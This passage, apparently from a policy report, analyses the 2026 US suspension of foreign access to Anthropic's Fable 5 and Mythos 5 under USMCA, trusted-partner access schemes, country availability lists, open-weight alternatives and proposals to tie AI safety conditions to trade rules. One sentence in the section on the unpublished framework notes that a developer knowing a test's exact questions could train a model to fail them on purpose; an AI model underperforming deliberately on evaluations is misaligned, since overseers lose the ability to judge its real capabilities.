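Canada would first have to show that the digital trade chapter applied. The chapter covers government measures that affect trade by electronic means, and a licence requirement is a government measure even if it binds only one company. The exclusions for government procurement and government-held information might remove some public hospitals from the case, but not a private clinic.

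The United States could reply that the letter restricted a service and that the services chapter should govern it. Article 19.2 does make measures on electronically delivered services subject to that chapter, but it does so as a clarification and does not make the data-flow clause inapplicable. A panel would therefore probably apply both chapters.

A better American argument is that the letter controlled who could use a model and stopped information from crossing the border only as a side effect. But the department's own theory would help Canada, because the department had to treat serving a user in Toronto as an export to bring remote access under the export regulations. American lawyers would find it awkward to defend that position in a Washington court and then tell a USMCA panel that the letter had nothing to do with cross-border transfers. The American argument would hold for Canadians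 living in the United States, because their queries did not need to leave the country.

The definition of "covered person" appears to contain a drafting mistake. Article 19.1 includes any "service supplier of a Party" and refers to article 15.1 for the meaning. But article 15.1, in the International Trade Administration's *Cross-Border Trade in Services* (2023), defines only a "service supplier of *another* Party", as a person of a party who supplies a service or seeks to. The difference could decide whether Anthropic is a covered person. The United States would argue that the treaty does not protect an American company from its own government. Canada would answer that the negotiators wrote "another Party" in the source-code article and in the footnote to article 19.11, and deliberately left it out here.

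Canada doesn't need to win that argument, because the clinic should count as a covered person whatever Anthropic's status is. The clinic is a Canadian business that supplies medical services, and it needed the model's answers for that business. In its case, the letter probably restricted a transfer that article 19.11 protects. Someone in Toronto who used Fable 5 at home to plan a holiday would have to rely on Anthropic's business instead.

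### The public-policy exception

The United States would then have to justify the restriction. Keeping a powerful hacking tool from foreign intelligence services is easily a legitimate public policy objective, but it is less clear that requiring a licence for every foreigner was necessary to achieve it.

Canada could propose several narrower measures. The department could have limited the letter to the countries that section 744.22 names, or ordered Anthropic to fix the safeguards by a certain date. It could also have asked the company to switch off the cybersecurity functions and leave the rest available, since a clinic that uses a model to summarise patients' histories doesn't need those functions. The department's conduct would support Canada's case, because within 18 days it had accepted security commitments in place of the ban.

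The United States would reply that a government can't negotiate safeguards in an afternoon, and that only a broad order could reliably stop access while officials studied the risk. This argument is fairly persuasive for the first few days, but less so by 26 June. By then the department had already approved a list of American organisations, while a Canadian clinic could still get access only through an individual licence.

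The United States would also have to show that it had not discriminated arbitrarily. An American criminal could have exploited the same flaw as a Canadian one, but the letter restricted only foreigners. The department could answer that American police can arrest an American user but would find it much harder to reach someone abroad. That is a fair reason to treat users in distant or hostile countries differently, but it is less convincing for Canada, which has an extradition treaty with the United States.

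Another difficulty is that, under the footnote to article 19.11, the exception does not cover a measure that disadvantages foreign suppliers solely because data crosses a border. The United States could reply that the letter also covered foreigners on American soil, so the border was not the only basis. It could add that Canadian companies suffered no disadvantage in the first two weeks, because their American rivals had lost the models too. Canada would have a stronger claim for the last few days, from 26 June, when the approved American organisations had Mythos 5 and comparable Canadian ones did not.

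Overall, the United States would probably lose on the public-policy exception, at least for the later part of the suspension.

### The security exception

The security exception would very likely reverse that result. Article 32.2, in the International Trade Administration's *Exceptions and General Provisions* (2023), covers the whole agreement and lets each government decide what its security requires. A panel could at most ask whether the United States had acted in good faith and whether the measure had some plausible connection to security.

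In *The Off Switch* (2026), the Canadian trade lawyer Barry Appleton argues that the letter might fail even this review, because if the flaw was as minor as Anthropic claimed, it may not have amounted to an essential security interest. The House members' questions would help Canada here. If other public models could do the same things and stayed online, the department would have to explain why it acted only against Anthropic. The company was already in dispute with the Pentagon, which had declared it a supply-chain risk after talks over military use of its models broke down.

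The United States would need only a plausible security reason, and the department would not have to prove that its assessment was right. Anthropic itself had warned that an earlier Mythos model's abilities made it too risky to distribute widely. Kessler testified that the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks of disseminating the models, and named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the office that does such assessments. To win, Canada would have to show that the security reason was a pretext, which would probably require internal documents. The United States could refuse to hand these over, because Article 32.2 also lets a party withhold information when it determines that disclosure would harm its security.

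Most likely, the letter restricted transfers that article 19.11 protects, but the security exception permitted it. Canada would also have had little to gain from winning, because a panel takes months and the suspension lasted 18 days. The clinic could not have used the treaty in an American court either, because the US law that implements USMCA gives no effect to a provision that conflicts with American law, as FedLexGraph's *United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement Implementation* shows. USMCA could still have helped diplomatically by giving Canada a legal complaint to raise in the joint review, which began the day Fable 5 came back.

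### Why services rules protect the seller

USMCA's services chapter would have helped the clinic even less than the data-flow clause. It applies to measures on cross-border trade "by a service supplier of another Party", so Canada can use it when the United States obstructs a Canadian seller. In June, the US government stopped an American seller, and the clinic was the buyer.

The chapter's main duties, national treatment and most-favoured-nation treatment, also give a Canadian customer no right to buy from an American company. The WTO's services agreement has much the same gap. Even if its most-favoured-nation duty protected buyers, it would not have helped much, because the letter treated every foreign country alike.

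Canadian companies that sell services as well as buy them would have a better claim. Suppose a Toronto company built legal software on Fable 5 and sold it to law firms in New York. The chapter covers measures on the "purchase or use of" a service, so Canada could argue that the United States had denied a Canadian supplier a tool that its American competitors were free to use. The argument has a practical weakness, since the competitors lost Fable 5 as well, and the security exception applies to this chapter too. Still, it would be an ordinary services claim, which a hospital that treats only local patients doesn't have.

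The rules are much stricter when a government blocks a foreign model than when it withholds its own. Appleton considers the reverse case, in which Canada orders an American model to shut down in Canada. If a comparable Canadian model kept running, the order would probably breach article 19.4, which forbids less favourable treatment of another party's digital products and has no public-policy exception of its own. The June letter disadvantaged an American product, so article 19.4 did not apply to it. Article 19.10 addresses users' interests more directly by recognising that consumers benefit from access to the online services of their choice, but it states a principle and creates no duty.

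Appleton thinks the important difference between the two countries is political, because both have the same security exception and Canada has never used it. That is true of the exception, but the duties also favour the country that makes the models. Canada needs a legal justification to keep an American model out, while the United States needs one to withhold a model from Canadians only under the data-flow clause, and article 32.2 provides that justification.

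### Allies ask for trusted access

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, three days after the letter. At a dinner on 15 June, representatives of several member countries raised with Lutnick the idea of a "trusted partners" scheme that would let allied countries or companies use the most advanced American models. They argued that wider access would help them defend against cyberattacks from rivals, above all China, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a 'trusted partners' route to America's top AI models*. The talks were exploratory and produced no agreement.

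The proposal resembled the list that Lutnick approved eleven days later, but that list contained American organisations. The allies were asking for discretionary approval, which the United States could withdraw as easily as grant. They had some reason to prefer this to a legal claim, because Japan, Britain and the EU members of the G7 are not in USMCA, and only Japan had a comparable digital trade agreement with the United States.

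Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president responsible for technology sovereignty, called the cutoff "another wake-up call" for Europe. Kerry (2026) quotes her in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* and reports that foreign diplomats were already frustrated because Anthropic's early access programme for Mythos had at first been open only to Americans. The British had more reason than most to feel ill-treated. Their AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), but they lost access to the model along with everyone else.

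Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had launched a national AI strategy on 4 June, with plans for public AI services and for computing power under Canadian control. Appleton used the shutdown to argue that Canada must build that capacity before it bargains over treaty clauses, because a treaty is worth little to a country that depends on the other side's infrastructure. He is right that article 19.11 would not have kept Fable 5 running. But a domestic substitute would take years to build, and in the meantime a Canadian clinic would be better off with a second foreign supplier or an open-weight model on a local server.

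Cameron Kerry was acting US commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the extent of American surveillance. He compares the suspension to that episode and expects it to push foreign governments towards their own AI projects, of which he counts about 135 in 46 countries. He also thinks the suspension undermined the administration's plan to export complete packages of American AI. The comparison seems fair, because any government considering such a package had seen an American agency stop a model on a Friday evening without notice.

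The administration said that Anthropic had not responded seriously to officials' concerns and that the models' spread abroad posed a real risk. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done through a transparent and fair statutory process grounded in technical facts. The two sides disagreed less about whether the government should have this power than about how it should use it. The administration's account explains why officials wanted to act quickly, but not why they treated Canadian and British users the same as Russian ones.

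Kessler also told the House committee in July that he expected more rules on the release of frontier models. A Democratic member asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward, since the June executive order is voluntary. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order. After the suspension, a developer that declines to take part risks receiving a letter like the one Anthropic received, and its foreign customers would lose access first.

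## Which countries can use frontier models, July to December 2026

Since Fable 5 became available again on 1 July 2026, people in most countries have been able to open an account and use a frontier model sold to the public. Some countries are not on the companies' lists of supported places. In supported countries, the most capable new models sometimes go first to a small number of organisations, and since the summer the US government has influenced which ones.

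### Who gets a new model first

Before the June executive order proposed that the government help choose "trusted partners", Anthropic and OpenAI decided on their own who got early access to models with the strongest cyber abilities. Anthropic gave its Mythos models to members of Project Glasswing, who use them to find security flaws in important software before attackers do. OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak.

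In July, CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that the government would have to approve both lists from then on (The Next Web, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, 2026). Approval would come through Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House had launched that week. The order published in the Federal Register had called for a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches, but gave it no role in deciding who may use a model. Quartz (2026) reports that the change put the future of Glasswing and Daybreak in doubt. The White House disputed CNBC's account. An official said that companies take part by choice and that nobody in government approves their releases.

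The official was right that no statute requires a developer to submit its list, but the launch of GPT-5.6 suggests that practice differs from the law. The model's limited release began on 26 June, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI had therefore waited nearly two weeks for permission it did not legally need. The think tank, which is close to the Democrats, attributes the wait to what had just happened to Anthropic.

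For a model like Mythos 5, which Anthropic does not sell to the public, the choice of partners matters more to a hospital than a two-week delay. The order directs federal agencies to help American rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such models where appropriate, but it has no similar provision for hospitals abroad. It also creates no right enforceable against the government, so an organisation that officials leave off a list can't use the order to challenge them.

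### The unpublished framework

The administration finished its voluntary framework for developers in August. It had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Officials were refusing to release information about it in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

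Trump's AI framework leaves out open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes lobbyist Joseph Hoefer as saying it was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen, two advanced Chinese open models. The framework relies on developers cooperating with the US government, which Chinese companies have little reason to do.

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes uncertainty about how a company becomes a trusted partner. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, large developers have read the framework, but officials left most open-source developers out of the preview. A coalition of groups from the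 left and the right wants the framework published.

The administration has a reasonable case for classifying the order's test of cyber abilities, because a developer that knew the exact questions could train its model to fail them on purpose. That doesn't justify hiding the rules on who may apply for early access. Without those rules, a foreign government that wants early access for its power companies can't tell what it would have to offer.

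In September, the White House asked for a US review of new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's AI Security Institute tests them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Its stated reason was that both companies are American. If the companies comply, British officials will learn about the risks of models that British hospitals may soon want to buy later than they otherwise would.

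The Center for American Progress, where Conner is vice president for technology policy, fears political favouritism, such as a president naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. It accepts that the government may need to restrict a dangerous model, but wants Congress to provide for disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. The abuse is hypothetical, but nothing made public would prevent it. Disclosure would also let users abroad learn why they had lost a service.

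### Mythos in more than 15 countries

About 50 organisations had access to an early version of Mythos in April (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). In June Anthropic planned to add about 150 more in over 15 countries. The telecoms company BT was the first British firm to join publicly (Hale, 2026, *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing*). A few Indian organisations also got access, but nobody has disclosed their names (Free Press Journal, *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*). By then the programme had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

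After the June suspension, Anthropic and the administration went ahead with the expansion, but the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*.

An agreement to provide a model may not lead to prompt access. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that the EU reached an agreement with Anthropic in early June to give Mythos 5 to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The agreement had apparently not yet produced a working account by 1 July, when a European Commission spokesman was still looking forward to "intensifying" talks about access and said that the EU had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios that trusted partners should help set the controls rather than have them imposed.

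If the number of countries is close to 15, more than nine in ten countries will have no member. Their users still benefit indirectly. The Jakarta hospital will be safer if the companies that write its software use Mythos to fix flaws in it, wherever they are based. But a hospital that relies on a small Indonesian software company may have to wait until weaker models can find the same flaws.

Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that countries will receive different versions of the same American models. It compares this to fighter aircraft, the best of which the United States has sometimes kept for itself while selling allies more controlled versions. A model that runs in an American data centre differs from an aircraft because the provider can remove functions or end the service after the sale. The essay calls on Washington to tell allies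 what determines which version they receive, when it may restrict access, and what protects them against a sudden withdrawal.

The essay's prediction goes further than the evidence. The companies have delayed one model and reserved another for selected users, but the essay gives no example of an American company selling foreigners a weaker version of a model that Americans can buy. Its three questions are still good, and an ally can't answer any of them from public documents.

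### The companies' lists

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish a list of the countries they serve. Google's list for the Gemini API and Google AI Studio, its developer tools, leaves out Afghanistan, Belarus, China, Cuba, Hong Kong, Iran, Macau, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia and Syria. Google suggests that developers in unlisted countries try the same API through Vertex AI, its cloud service, so a country missing from the list may still have access.

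The countries missing from Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* include Afghanistan, Belarus, the Central African Republic, China and Cuba. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* also omits Belarus but lists Afghanistan. OpenAI warns that it may suspend the accounts of people who use its services from unsupported places.

Voidly (2026), a research group that tracks internet censorship, attributes the absence of American chatbots from countries such as Iran, Cuba and Syria to US sanctions and export controls. But US law doesn't explain every absence. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are subject to the same American sanctions, yet only OpenAI offers its chatbot in Afghanistan, and Google serves developers in the Central African Republic while Anthropic doesn't serve the country at all. In these cases American law seems to allow a service, and a company has decided not to provide one, perhaps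 because checking customers there would cost more than those customers would pay.

Access to American frontier models from China depends mostly on the policies of American companies. US export controls stop Chinese companies from buying the best chips, but they don't generally forbid American companies to serve users in China. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still decline to do so. In September 2025 Anthropic also began refusing service to companies majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever they operate, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). The rule also covers owners from Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Decoder describes it as the first such change by a major American AI company, meant to close a loophole in the earlier regional limits.

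Under this rule, a private clinic in Singapore with a majority owner in Shanghai can't use Claude, while its locally owned neighbour can. The chip controls also depend on a company's parent, but a chip buyer can at least apply to BIS for a licence. The clinic has nobody to apply to except Anthropic. A trade case wouldn't help either, unless a government was behind Anthropic's decision.

### Blocks, bans and delays at the user's end

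Governments also keep foreign models out. In June 2026, Voidly found about 20 cases in which a company had made an AI service unavailable in a country and about 20 in which a state had done so. The companies mostly withheld chatbots. The states mostly blocked the online hub where developers share open models and datasets, which affects people who want to download a model and run it themselves.

Voidly's *AI Services Censorship Report* (2026) used data from OONI, a project whose volunteers run software that tests whether websites load. The report covered 74 countries between 12 and 25 April, and found ChatGPT fully blocked in one country and signs of interference in 12 more. Every test of ChatGPT's website from China failed, but every test of Claude's succeeded. The successful tests show only that Claude's website can be reached from China, where Anthropic still doesn't accept customers.

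The report also found interference with all five American addresses it tested from Russia, where 3.8% to 8.1% of tests gave abnormal results. Those rates are low enough that ordinary network faults may explain some of the abnormal results. China's blocks have been uneven for years. *Measuring DNS Censorship of Generative AI Platforms* (2024) found that China blocked ChatGPT's address but not OpenAI's main website, and blocked some chatbots and comparison sites but not similar ones.

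Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, xAI's chatbot, for several weeks because it could generate sexually explicit fake images of people, according to Surfshark. Surfshark has an interest in the subject because it sells software that gets round such blocks. Two of the three countries had already signed or were about to sign reciprocal trade agreements that forbid discrimination against American digital services. Under such an agreement, a government can fairly easily defend banning a product for a harm it causes if it treats other products with the same fault the same way.

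A data law can also delay a launch, even in a very large market. By May 2023 Google had released its chatbot Bard in about 180 countries and territories, but it held Bard back from the EU until it had addressed privacy concerns from Ireland's Data Protection Commission. Bard's successor, Gemini, is now available across the EU.

Large providers have since found a way to meet many data rules. Anthropic lets customers choose where Claude stores their data and processes their questions, according to its *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are*. They can choose Europe, the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India or Australia, using data centres run by Amazon, Google or Microsoft. A hospital in Canada can use this service only through Amazon's cloud. Regional processing may cost more, and some advanced features vary between clouds. Anthropic lists Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku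 4.5 as the models it offers this way and does not mention Fable.

Indonesia isn't on that list. If the Health Law requires processing inside the country, a data centre in Singapore doesn't help the Jakarta hospital. Under a processing rule, a Japanese or Indian hospital pays more and perhaps loses some features, but an Indonesian hospital can lose access to the model altogether. This fits Maciel's warning that such rules do the most harm in markets where a provider sees no reason to build.

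### How well the lists predict use

It is easier to establish where a company offers a model than how many people there use it. *State of AI* (2026) analysed 100 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers a single connection to many companies' models. It divides use by world region and warns that the figures reflect OpenRouter's own customers. They leave out people who use ChatGPT directly and hospitals that contract with a developer, so they can't serve as national rates of AI use. They also count tokens rather than people, so one programmer whose software calls a model all day may account for more of the total than a hospital full of doctors asking occasional questions.

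A company's list can also be a poor guide to who uses its model. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) combined old versions of OpenAI's list with an estimate of how often scientists had used ChatGPT in their papers, and found more use in countries where OpenAI prohibited it. Scientists in those countries probably had more to gain from help with English, and many could get around OpenAI's block. The study covers an early version of ChatGPT and one profession, so it doesn't show that restrictions always fail. A hospital, for example, can't easily rely on an account for its daily work if the provider may suspend it, even if individual doctors can open one.

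### Europe and Canada

European governments have responded to the June suspension by negotiating for access to American models and spending on their own models. The EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica in late June, and an EU delegation went to the United States to plan a technology dialogue on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity. The Commission's spokesman told Axios that the EU's laws were not up for negotiation. In July the Commission published an action plan on cybersecurity and AI, which aims to improve Europe's ability to evaluate models and to set up secure access to the most advanced ones.

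The German Marshall Fund, a think tank on US-European relations, reports that the Commission's Tech Sovereignty Package and the EU's next long-term budget put more money into European technology. The think tank expects governments to move national security data to European systems first and leave most commercial users on American ones. France's domestic intelligence agency announced in June that it would replace the American company Palantir with a French one, ChapsVision, for large-scale data processing, and its German counterpart has also switched to a European supplier.

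Those contracts are for data analysis, which European companies already do well. A frontier model is much harder to replace. France has Mistral, a growing AI developer, but according to the Chicago Policy Review essay, Europe lacks much of what it needs to keep training new generations of models, including cheap energy, cloud companies as large as America's and a single capital market. The German Marshall Fund doesn't think full independence is achievable either. For several years, European policy will probably do more to reduce the damage from another suspension than to make one irrelevant.

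Canada has looked for other partners, and on 30 October 2026 it concluded negotiations with the EU on a digital trade agreement, less than eight months after they began. The European Commission's *EU and Canada conclude negotiations on a digital trade agreement* (2026) describes a framework for trusted data flows that prevents unjustified restrictions, along with rules on electronic contracts, signatures and invoices, and protection against online fraud and unwanted messages. Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-European Union Digital Trade Agreement* lists areas that Canada can still regulate, including privacy, public-sector data, government procurement, cybersecurity and national security. Neither government's announcement mentions AI.

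The agreement should make it easier for a private clinic in Toronto to send a patient's history to a Mistral model in France, or for a French clinic to use a model from Cohere, a Canadian developer. The exception for public-sector data probably excludes most Canadian hospitals. The agreement gives Canada no new claim on the United States, so it would not have kept Fable 5 running in June. How much it improves access depends on whether European and Canadian companies have models that the clinics want.

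The two sides have not yet signed the agreement. Lawyers must check the text and translators must put it into all the EU's languages before the Commission can send it to the Council and the European Parliament. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs at Cohere, told Axios that governments would work with the American system where they could and "build around what we can't".

### China's proposed controls

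China may restrict its own models too. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) describes proposed regulations that would clarify which AI technologies Chinese companies may take abroad. They cover top-ranked foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many uses), AI agents, chip design and large computing clusters. China used such rules in 2020, when it added recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted technologies, which gave the government a say over any sale of TikTok.

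The effect on most foreign users depends mainly on whether putting a model's weights online would count as an export. If it did, and officials often refused permission, countries that the United States cuts off could no longer fall back on the best Chinese models. If the rules covered only sales and transfers to particular foreign partners, they would barely affect a user such as a hospital in Jakarta. The proposal had not stopped publication by 4 November, when the Chinese developer Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, about two weeks after the DIGITIMES report.

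China also has a reason to be lenient. Open models attract users to Chinese companies in countries that have grown wary of American suppliers, and restricting those models would reduce the influence China gains this way. If China did restrict them, its rules would work much like the American ones, and foreign users would depend on the decisions of officials in Beijing.

### How far behind the open models are

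Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models on sale to the public on 3 December 2026, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which compares benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) dates from October, before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, so the gap may have changed.

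Open-weight models weaken export controls because nobody can recall a file that people have already downloaded. If the US government suspended a closed model again, a hospital with suitable chips could switch to an open-weight model about as capable as the best closed models of three months earlier. That would usually be good enough for summarising patients' histories. On the day CNBC reported on Gold Eagle, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, wrote that the rest of the world "won't play by our rules" if the United States slowed itself down.

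Open models lag further behind in cybersecurity, the area officials worried about in June, so the controls have more effect there. Restricting a model like Mythos 5 could give defenders roughly half a year to repair software before open models caught up. That would help if defenders used the time, but it would not justify keeping a model from allied hospitals for years.

Open weights also make access to AI models less dependent on trade rules. When a hospital runs a model on its own computers, the patient's history never crosses a border, so the hospital needs no data-flow clause and can comply with a rule that requires local processing. A regulator can download and examine the weights without asking the developer, which avoids the dispute over source-code clauses. A government can therefore keep strict data rules and still have a capable model, although its hospitals would have to give up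 the newest closed models.

Open models are a limited fallback. Large ones need many chips, and since November BIS has required Indonesian companies to get a licence for advanced chips. Someone also has to install the model, update it and keep its safeguards working. Trade commitments can also narrow the choice of models. If Taiwan's reciprocal agreement stops its cloud companies from hosting Chinese models, their best open alternative may be an American one, about three months further behind the frontier. The supply of new open models depends on companies continuing to publish them, which the Chinese proposal could change.

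The table sorts the causes of exclusion by the instrument behind them.

| Instrument | Who decides | Example | Could a trade rule help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US sanctions | US government | American chatbots absent from Iran and Cuba | Hardly, because security exceptions are broad |
| US export control on a model | Commerce Department | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 | Only USMCA's data-flow clause applied, and its security exception probably allowed the order |
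| US export control on chips | Commerce Department | Licences for Indonesian companies since November 2026 | The WTO's goods treaty limits export restrictions, but has a security exception |
| Informal US approval | White House and the developer | Early access to Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 | Unclear, because no published rule exists to challenge |
| Company policy | The developer | Claude for Chinese-owned companies; Claude in Afghanistan | No, unless a government is behind the policy |
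| Network block | The user's government | ChatGPT in China | Possibly, if the government has made a services commitment |
| Product ban | The user's government | Grok in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines | Only if the ban discriminates or goes too far |
| Data law | The user's government | Bard's delay in the EU; processing rules for Indonesian health data | Yes, through data-flow clauses and localisation bans, within their exceptions |
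| Proposed Chinese export control | Chinese government | Top-ranked Chinese models, if the rules cover published weights | Probably not for services; unclear for downloads |

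## Whether trade rules can carry safety conditions, and how they compare with export controls

The US government withdrew its June controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and cooperate with officials. In effect, Anthropic accepted a safety condition, meaning a requirement that someone must meet for users to get or keep access to a model. The Commerce Department and Anthropic settled this themselves, and the foreign hospitals and companies that had lost access had no say. Several researchers have proposed putting safety conditions into trade rules instead, so that other governments could help write them and insist on the access promised in return.

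### Proposals from 2023 to 2026

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) briefly raised the possibility that governments would one day limit access to powerful AI in countries that regulate it badly. A few weeks later, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) set out a detailed plan based on a similar idea. States would create an International AI Organization, which would certify countries rather than companies. To qualify, a country would need laws that meet international standards and a regulator able to enforce them. In one version, the country would license the training of any model that uses more than about 10^24 operations, the companies that train such models, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. That training threshold is a hundred times lower than the one the Diffusion Rule later used for model weights.

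Under the plan proposed by Trager and colleagues, certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export chips and models to those countries. Sanctions often fail because each government hopes that another will bear the cost, so the plan could require every country to write these restrictions into its own law or lose its certificate. Enforcement would then happen by default, and a government would have to make a political effort to stop it. Trager and colleagues admit that the arrangement could collapse if a few large markets left.

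The design is borrowed from bodies that set rules for aviation, shipping and money laundering. The closest parallel is the Financial Action Task Force, which publishes lists of countries with weak money-laundering controls. The share of countries complying with its recommendations reportedly rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but it is hard to tell whether money laundering fell. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also draws lessons from trade and shipping treaties, and concludes that AI governance can't simply copy them.

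In November 2023, the Brookings Institution report *Toward international cooperation on foundational AI models* (Meltzer, 2023) proposed smaller changes to ordinary trade agreements. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to base product rules on international standards, but covers only goods. It could apply to a model built into a medical scanner, but not to the same model when a hospital uses it over a network. Meltzer wants new agreements to extend this requirement to services, to base AI regulation on risk assessments, and to let countries accept each other's tests and audits. He leaves out national security and the problem of aligning very advanced AI with human goals, because trade agreements may not suit them. His proposal therefore wouldn't address the kind of concern behind the June letter.

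Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a system modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which only countries with certified AI regulation could import the most advanced chips. Limiting chip imports has a practical advantage over limiting imports of AI products, because a handful of companies control many steps in making the chips. But Belfield assumes that better models will keep needing much more computing power, and accepts that his case would be much weaker if better algorithms replaced that extra computing power.

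Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and asked what would persuade states to join a safety treaty. They considered joint research, trade, and benefit-sharing, which means distributing AI resources to countries that lack them. They judged trade and benefit-sharing the most promising, partly because an earlier study of treaties in many fields had found that trade and finance treaties with enforcement provisions worked best. That study is reasonable evidence about treaties in general, but nobody has tested whether its finding holds for AI. The treaty they propose would need both the United States and China, so it would be harder to conclude than a trade agreement between two friendly countries.

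Kushe and Mugdha (2025) start from that difficulty in *Why Free Trade Agreements are the Best Bet*. They think a global AI treaty is improbable and want governments to try out binding rules in one trade agreement at a time. They count only 18 agreements with substantive AI provisions, which are mostly promises to cooperate. They propose a duty to report AI safety incidents that may cross borders, and a duty to give advance notice of export controls on chips and computing infrastructure, "except in urgent national security circumstances". The notice requirement would not cover models, and even if it did, the US government would presumably have applied the exception to the June letter.

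In May 2026, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to include cooperation on AI regulation in all future digital trade agreements. It made the request in a non-binding resolution, *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy* (2026), which also called for a worldwide minimum of protection against the most serious risks. The Parliament also asked for EU export controls to cover advanced AI more fully, so it evidently saw trade agreements and export controls as compatible.

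### Four kinds of safety condition

These proposals would use trade rules in four ways. The most modest is an exception, which lets a government keep a safety law that might otherwise break a trade commitment. The EU–Singapore agreement has one in its footnote on safe and trustworthy AI, and USMCA has one for regulators who need source code in a specific investigation. The European Parliament wants digital agreements to preserve the technical access that regulators need. Kushe and Mugdha want a clarification that source-code clauses don't stop governments from asking about the security of AI infrastructure. Exceptions are fairly easy to negotiate because they require little of the other side. But they don't oblige anyone to make a model safer, or give users such as hospitals a right to use one.

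Mutual recognition of tests, in which a country accepts the results of tests carried out abroad, does more for access. For example, a laboratory in the exporting country can check a medical device against the importing country's rules before it ships. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) makes the commercial case for compatible AI rules, which spare a company the cost of adapting its product to each market. With mutual recognition, a small country might get a new model sooner because the provider wouldn't have to wait for a separate local test.

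For the most sensitive tests, governments may have to trust each other's results. Scholefield and colleagues note that a government testing institute may be able to examine weights closely only for models developed in its own country. They also quote the British institute's warning that current tests can't certify a system as safe. A Canadian regulator that accepted an American result would therefore learn which dangerous abilities the testers had found, but would still have to decide whether the model was good enough for its hospitals.

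A condition can also exchange access for safeguards. The supplier's government promises not to cut off chips or models, and in return the recipient country or the provider takes agreed precautions. Nuclear suppliers have long made similar bargains, and the Qatar chip deal also ties exports to customer checks and access controls. The precautions a recipient country can offer depend on what crosses the border. If weights or chips go to Jakarta, Indonesia can guard the building and check who uses the machines. If a doctor in Jakarta uses a model hosted in a data centre in Virginia, the provider controls nearly all the safeguards, so most of the precautions have to apply to the provider.

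The harshest kind of safety condition restricts trade with countries that stay outside the agreement. Trager and colleagues would combine import limits with a "no undercut" policy, under which one member wouldn't sell what another had refused to sell. This would put real pressure on a country that wanted to export AI products. But a customs officer can't tell whether a chair's designer used an uncertified model, and since many companies now use Chinese open-weight models, a literal import ban could cover a large share of ordinary goods.

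The legal risk is also larger than their discussion of WTO law suggests. They expect trade limits based on international standards to pass the WTO's necessity test if the limits actually reduce risk. That seems plausible, but a state must also avoid arbitrary discrimination. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled on an American ban on shrimp from countries that the United States had not certified as protecting sea turtles. It accepted the ban's aim but faulted the United States for, among other things, excluding shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets by boats from uncertified countries. The United States then made its certification rules more flexible, and in 2001 the Appellate Body accepted the revised rules. An AI agreement would probably need similar flexibility, such as a way for a careful developer in an uncertified country to qualify on its own.

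### What labour and environmental clauses changed

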